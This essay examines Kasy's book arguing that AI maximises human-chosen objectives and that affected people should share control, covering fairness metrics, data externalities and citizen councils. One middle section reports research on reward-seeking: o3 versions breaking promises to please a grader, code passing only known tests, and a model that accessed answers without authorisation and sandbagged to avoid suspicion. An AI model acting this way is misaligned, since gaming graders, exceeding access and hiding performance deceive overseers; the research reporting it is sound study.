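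The network's scores shifted very much as the losses required. With a weight of 0.99, an X-ray with only a 1.3% chance of showing pneumonia should get a score of about 0.56, which would badly mislead a doctor who read it as a probability. The surprise came when Caplin and colleagues corrected for this shift and compared what the networks had learned. If training simply minimized its loss, the network trained on each loss should have done best by that loss. The network trained with a weight of 0.7 did best on all three:

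| Loss used for the test | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| Weight 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

(Losses in hundredths; smaller is better.)

The differences are below half a percent but too regular to be chance. Caplin and colleagues found that the results fit a model in which training balances the stated loss against a hidden penalty for learning that nobody specified. For Kasy's purposes, "the network minimizes the loss" remains a very good approximation here, though the case shows that it is only an approximation, even for a narrow prediction task.

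### When models aim at the grader

Turner argued that systems need not pursue reward, but some language models now seem to do so. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, as when the boat in a well-known racing experiment went round in circles collecting points. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on the conclusion. The boat wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example by deciding not to cheat because a grader would probably notice.

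Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for its grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards the task. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. One copy's documents implied that its grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

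They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during training to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

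The late version of o3 probably fits a literal reading of "AI maximizes a reward" more closely than the other systems do, and it was also the most willing to act against what it believed its developers wanted. It pursued what it believed the grader would reward, which need not match any number that someone specified.

It is unclear how general this effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Milder problems are common, however. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, though it calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent".

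Researchers have begun to work out when training spreads a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. Suppose a model gives five right answers and five wrong ones, and four of the right answers are long-winded but only one of the wrong ones is. The covariance is 0.15 and the average reward is 0.5, so selecting fully for correctness would raise the share of long-winded answers by 0.3, from 50% to 80%. In a small simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of actions, a trait positively correlated with quality spread as the equation predicted, a negatively correlated one declined, and one that no action displayed could do neither.

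Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common, so that developers can address the causes of bad traits. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader checks helps in every game, while running right helps in only one. In its simple mathematical model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at the start. If this is correct, the problem could grow as companies train models on a wider range of tasks, although the Olmo result is a reason for caution.

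### "A number that some human picks"

Kasy dismisses the idea that AI could autonomously take over. He told the Stone Center, "Fundamentally, that's not how this technology works," and said "it's all about a number that some human picks". He thinks takeover stories serve certain interests by hiding the people behind the machine. Tao objects that machine behaviour can be a "relatively autonomous source of risk" even when everyone knows the objective.

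Højmark and colleagues describe cases that support Tao. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a published report on the model and its testing, describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The late version of o3 sometimes broke its promise even when its reasoning included an acknowledgment that this conflicted with its developers' intentions. Some models also recognized a setup as a test of reward-seeking and gave the answer they thought would look good, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

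Kasy could reasonably reply that the companies chose how to train these models and what to reward. The o3 run, for example, included no safety training. Calling the behaviour autonomous could hide those decisions, which is what he warns about.

The reply settles who is responsible, but it doesn't support Kasy's claim about how the technology works, which requires that choosing the number determine what the system does. Anthropic is unlikely to have meant to reward a solution made worse to avoid suspicion. These cases are far from machines defeating humanity, and Kasy may be right that this won't happen. But his reason for ruling it out is too weak, because people can choose the number and get a system that has learned to do something else.

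## How does the explanation support the book's political argument?

Kasy explains machine learning in order to reach a political conclusion, that people affected by automated decisions should share control over what the decisions aim for. The order varies between Kasy's working paper and the slides that Kasy made for the book in June 2025, but the argument comes to five steps:

1. AI systems maximize a measurable objective (a technical claim).
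2. Somebody has to pick the objective (also technical).
3. People's interests differ, so almost any objective produces winners and losers (empirical).
4. Whoever controls the means of prediction, which are data, computing power, expertise and energy, picks the objective (empirical).
5. The people affected should therefore share that control (moral).

The book's political conclusion depends on some view of what is good as well as on facts about AI. Kasy gives two reasons for the conclusion in the working paper, and Tao finds both in the book. The practical reason is that a company bound to maximize profit will not choose technology for the general good when that costs it money, so the choice should go to people whose interests are closer to everyone's. The other is that self-determination is worth having for its own sake, at work as well as in politics. The practical reason could turn out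 to be wrong, for example if citizens' panels picked objectives that left people worse off, but that would not refute the argument from self-determination.

### One firm, three applicants

The working paper's formula for decisions such as lending, E[*h*(*X*) · (*Y* − *c*)], also covers hiring. For hiring, *Y* is what a worker produces and *c* is the wage, so the objective is the firm's expected profit.

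Suppose three people apply, with predicted outputs of 70, 64 and 55, and the wage is 60. Hiring them would add 10, 4 and −5 to profit, so the firm hires the first two and makes 14. Now suppose the objective also counts a benefit of 8 to each person hired. The three applicants then contribute 18, 12 and 3, so the firm hires them all, although the predictions are the same. Profit falls to 9, so the owners lose 5, while the third applicant gains 8. A more accurate algorithm would not help anyone decide whether that is an improvement.

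Economists usually approach such questions with a social welfare function, *F*(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ). Each *V* measures how well one person is doing, and *F* determines how much each person counts. A full version for this firm would include its owners, applicants, customers and existing staff. If hiring the third applicant affects only the applicant and the owners, and a unit of benefit to the applicant counts *ω* times as much as a unit to the owners, hiring is worthwhile when 8*ω* > 5, or *ω* > 0.625.

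In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) reverse this calculation. They start from an organization's decisions and work out which weights would justify them. A firm that rejects the third applicant is acting as if *ω* were below 0.625. Kasy and Abebe propose these implied weights as one measure of how much power different people have.

In the book's introduction, Kasy judges a society only by how well its members fare. The working paper acknowledges that this approach is incompatible with libertarianism, which holds that an outcome is just if it results from private property and voluntary contracts. A libertarian could accept everything Kasy says about machine learning and still think that a firm should be free to choose whom it hires.

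### Who picks the objective in practice?

Kasy claims that control of the inputs brings control of the objective. This fits a social media company, which owns the data, runs the computers and employs the engineers. It is less obvious for a court, which has its own legal aims, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) partly support the claim there too. Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a tool that a for-profit company built to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that government agencies that buy such tools often fail to recognize that they are handing policy decisions to the developer.

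The claim can't be a strict rule, though, because Kasy's own strategy depends on exceptions. He lists unions, consumers, journalists, judges and politicians as possible "agents of change" who could push AI objectives towards social welfare. Most of them own no data centres, but they can make an objective less profitable through strikes, boycotts, bad press and lawsuits.

Autor, whose review calls the book's reframing "almost self-evidently correct", considers a different objection, that firms also use data, expertise and energy to make breakfast cereal, and people who dislike a cereal just don't buy it. He thinks Kasy answers it brilliantly by comparing AI companies to the English landowners who turned common land into private property, which is known as enclosure. The companies have done something similar with writing, pictures and personal information that people put online without expecting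 anyone to train a model on them.

Still, Autor says that Kasy doesn't fully address whether his arguments are specific to AI or apply to concentrated corporate power in general. The moral argument seems to be general, since Kasy writes in the working paper that modern societies accept democracy in politics but "plutocracy" in the economy, and that a good society would have democracy in both. A reader who doesn't think car factories should be controlled democratically would need some further reason to think AI should be.

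### When the system works as intended

Kasy thinks computer scientists tend to treat every harm from AI as an optimization error, a failure to maximize the intended objective. He argues that most public disputes about AI are instead conflicts of interest over what the objective should be.

A social media feed can have both problems. If it shows so much clickbait that users leave, the company loses money, and its engineers will want to fix the feed without anyone forcing them. If outrage keeps users scrolling and clicking on ads, the feed is doing what the company built it to do even if it damages political debate, and better engineering could make that damage worse.

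Asking whether the owner would want to fix a problem is a useful test, but the answer can be hard to find. *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI*, a left-wing review of the book in Jacobin, calls an algorithm's denial of fair mortgage approvals to Black applicants a design choice, not a glitch. That may be true, but a lender also loses money when it turns away people who would have repaid, so the harm alone doesn't show whether the lender would want to fix the algorithm. The same doubt applies to Kasy's example of a hiring algorithm that rules out people likely to have family-care duties. He says this is good for profits, which is true only if the algorithm is right about how they would perform.

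The distinction leads Kasy to criticize common tests of fairness. Under a test called predictive parity, a hiring system is fair if the people it hires from different groups are equally productive on average. Kasy and Abebe point out that an employer automatically passes this test if it predicts perfectly who will be productive and hires exactly those people to maximize profit.

To illustrate their argument, suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 80 are productive in one group and 60 in the other. An employer who can't tell who is productive hires all 200, because even the second group is worth its wages on average. This fails the test, since 80% of one group's hires are productive and only 60% of the other's. The employer then buys software that identifies the productive applicants, and hires only them. The system now passes because all hires in both groups are productive,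 but 60 people have lost a job, 40 of them from the group that was already behind.

Kasy and Abebe found a similar conflict in real data on COMPAS scores. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. One lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' scores by a point. The other predicted perfectly who would reoffend within two years. Defendants are "flagged" if they score above 4 out of 10.

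| Scores | Flagged people who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 |

Measured by predictive parity, fairness improves with each row of the table. But removing the adjustment widens the racial gap in jail time from about 12 days to about 23. Perfect prediction leaves the gap unchanged and adds about 13 days in jail for both groups. The jail figures are estimates that assume no unrecorded factor influenced both a defendant's score and the time served. Perfect prediction also gives everyone who reoffended the maximum score, which probably exaggerates the effect.

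This criticism doesn't apply to every fairness test. In a footnote, Kasy and Abebe exempt tests of "disparate impact", which don't refer to merit. A test that only compared how many people the firm hired from each group, for example, would not count profitability in a decision's favor. Where the criticism does apply, it has support outside Kasy's own work. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often make things worse for marginalized groups and can leave every group worse off.

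### Why individual data rights fall short

Kasy's second political conclusion is that giving each person control over their own data, as many privacy laws do, does not fully protect them. Machine learning looks for patterns across people, so a company can learn about someone from the data of others.

Differential privacy, a strict standard from computer science, requires that an algorithm's output be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data were included. In the working paper, Kasy limits the ratio of the two probabilities to at most exp(*ε*). If *ε* is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Engineers meet the standard by adding random noise.

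Kasy's example is a health insurer that wants to predict a disease from publicly known characteristics. It might offer patients €20 each for their medical records, with a guarantee of differential privacy, and then raise premiums by €300 for everyone at high risk once it has learned which characteristics predict the disease. A high-risk patient who refuses to sell still pays the €300, because one missing record doesn't change what the insurer learns. Each patient therefore does better by selling, yet those at high risk end up €280 worse off. They would have done better if they had all refused, but no patient can make that happen alone.

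Economists call such effects on other people externalities. Kasy adds in his brief that users often have little choice about sharing data, because they join a social network to reach the people already on it. Phone companies have to compete because customers can call people on other networks. Social media companies could also let users contact people on other networks, but Kasy says they deliberately prevent it.

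The insurance example shows convincingly that individual consent is not enough. Kasy overstates one detail when he writes in the brief that differential privacy leaves later decisions unaffected. Noise equivalent to about ten people hardly matters in a count of 10,000 patients but could hide a pattern among 50. Individual rights still protect people from other harms, such as an employer discovering their diagnosis.

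The example less clearly supports the kind of democratic control Kasy wants. A parliament could forbid insurers to charge patients more for having the disease. Such a conventional law would be a collective decision, as Kasy's argument requires, but it would give patients no control over the data or the algorithm.

### What the public needs to know

People need the systems explained to them before they can debate objectives. Kasy distinguishes three things an explanation might cover. According to Spring Magazine's review, the book argues that technology companies concentrate on the two that matter least for democratic control.

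| What to explain | Question | Who mainly needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision function | How does the system turn inputs into decisions? | Engineers |
| Individual decision | What would have changed the result in this case? | The person affected |
| Decision problem | What is the system trying to achieve, by what choices, with what data? | The public |

The decision problem is often easy to describe. For example, a firm could say that its hiring software selects applicants to maximize output minus wages, based on records of past employees. Kasy told the Stone Center that laws should first require such disclosure from anyone who runs an automated decision system. Later, he said, councils of randomly selected citizens could debate the objective and perhaps make binding changes. He cited Ireland, where about 100 randomly selected people spent a year on questions such as abortion and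 marriage equality.

Tao objects that disclosure doesn't make a system intelligible. A company could publish its objective, its data and every parameter of a neural network without anyone being able to say why it rejected a particular person. Kasy partly concedes this in his slides, where he gives "incompletely specified objectives" as the reason for explaining decision functions. As he stresses, almost every objective leaves out something people care about, so the public will often need to know what a system does as well as what its owner set it to maximize. Citizens need independent experts who can test the system and report back, but they don't have to study the parameters themselves.

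Tao's other objection concerns generative AI. Kasy's framework fits systems that make decisions within existing institutions, but persuasive chatbots, fake videos and personalized misinformation could influence what citizens believe before they meet to discuss an objective. Tao doesn't measure how serious this is, but it poses a problem for Kasy's solution because a citizens' council would depend on the same information as everyone else. Kasy responded to a related worry about polarization by arguing that people disagree less along party lines about AI in their own school, workplace or police department. That may help with polarization, but it doesn't protect people from being misled.

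### Systems that fail their owners too

Wang and colleagues make a case against many of the same systems without relying on a conflict of interest. They study what they call predictive optimization, in which an organization uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that it "fails on its own terms" because it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

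"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of the practice, and checked eight important ones for seven flaws. It found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight, although some came from similar systems or the paper's own analysis. In hiring, for instance, employers want good workers but can only train software on something they have measured, such as sales figures or clients' ratings of tutors. An employee who closes many sales may also be rude to customers and drive them away. In Kasy's formula, the *Y* the firm predicts is then not the *Y* it cares about, which harms the owners as well as the applicants.

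A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is an even clearer case. Hospitals and patients both want to detect sepsis, so a vote on the objective would not have improved the tool. Its developer, Epic, claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured its score at 0.63.

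Kasy writes that when AI harms people, "the problem is usually not that an algorithm did not perfectly optimize". Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases for their importance, so the cases can't show how often he is right, but they are evidence that ordinary failure is common enough to need its own remedy. Wang and colleagues would make developers prove that a system works before using it on people, and would sometimes replace prediction with a lottery among qualified applicants. They leave out structural objections, such as calls to overhaul the whole criminal justice system, because officials can dismiss those as beyond their control. The two approaches are compatible, since a democratic council could ask for proof of accuracy before it discussed the objective.

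### If the system learns something else

Kasy's claim that AI maximizes an objective describes training well, but trained systems sometimes pursue something other than the objective people chose. This affects other steps of his argument less. Somebody still picks the training objective, people's interests still differ, and the companies that own the computers still make most of the choices, though they have less control over the result than Kasy suggests.

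The moral conclusion holds whether or not AI is optimization. If a bank rejects loan applicants using rules that an employee wrote by hand, those applicants have the same claim to a say in the rules. The claim is arguably stronger when a system is unreliable, because the people affected also bear the risk of unintended mistakes.

The decisions people should have a say in depend on whether a system reliably pursues the objective chosen for it. If it does, a council's main task would be to choose that objective well. If it doesn't, the council would also need power over how developers test the system, where they may use it and when they must switch it off. It would also depend heavily on technical research into what systems have learned. Much of that research belongs to alignment, a field Kasy regards as a distraction from conflicts between people.
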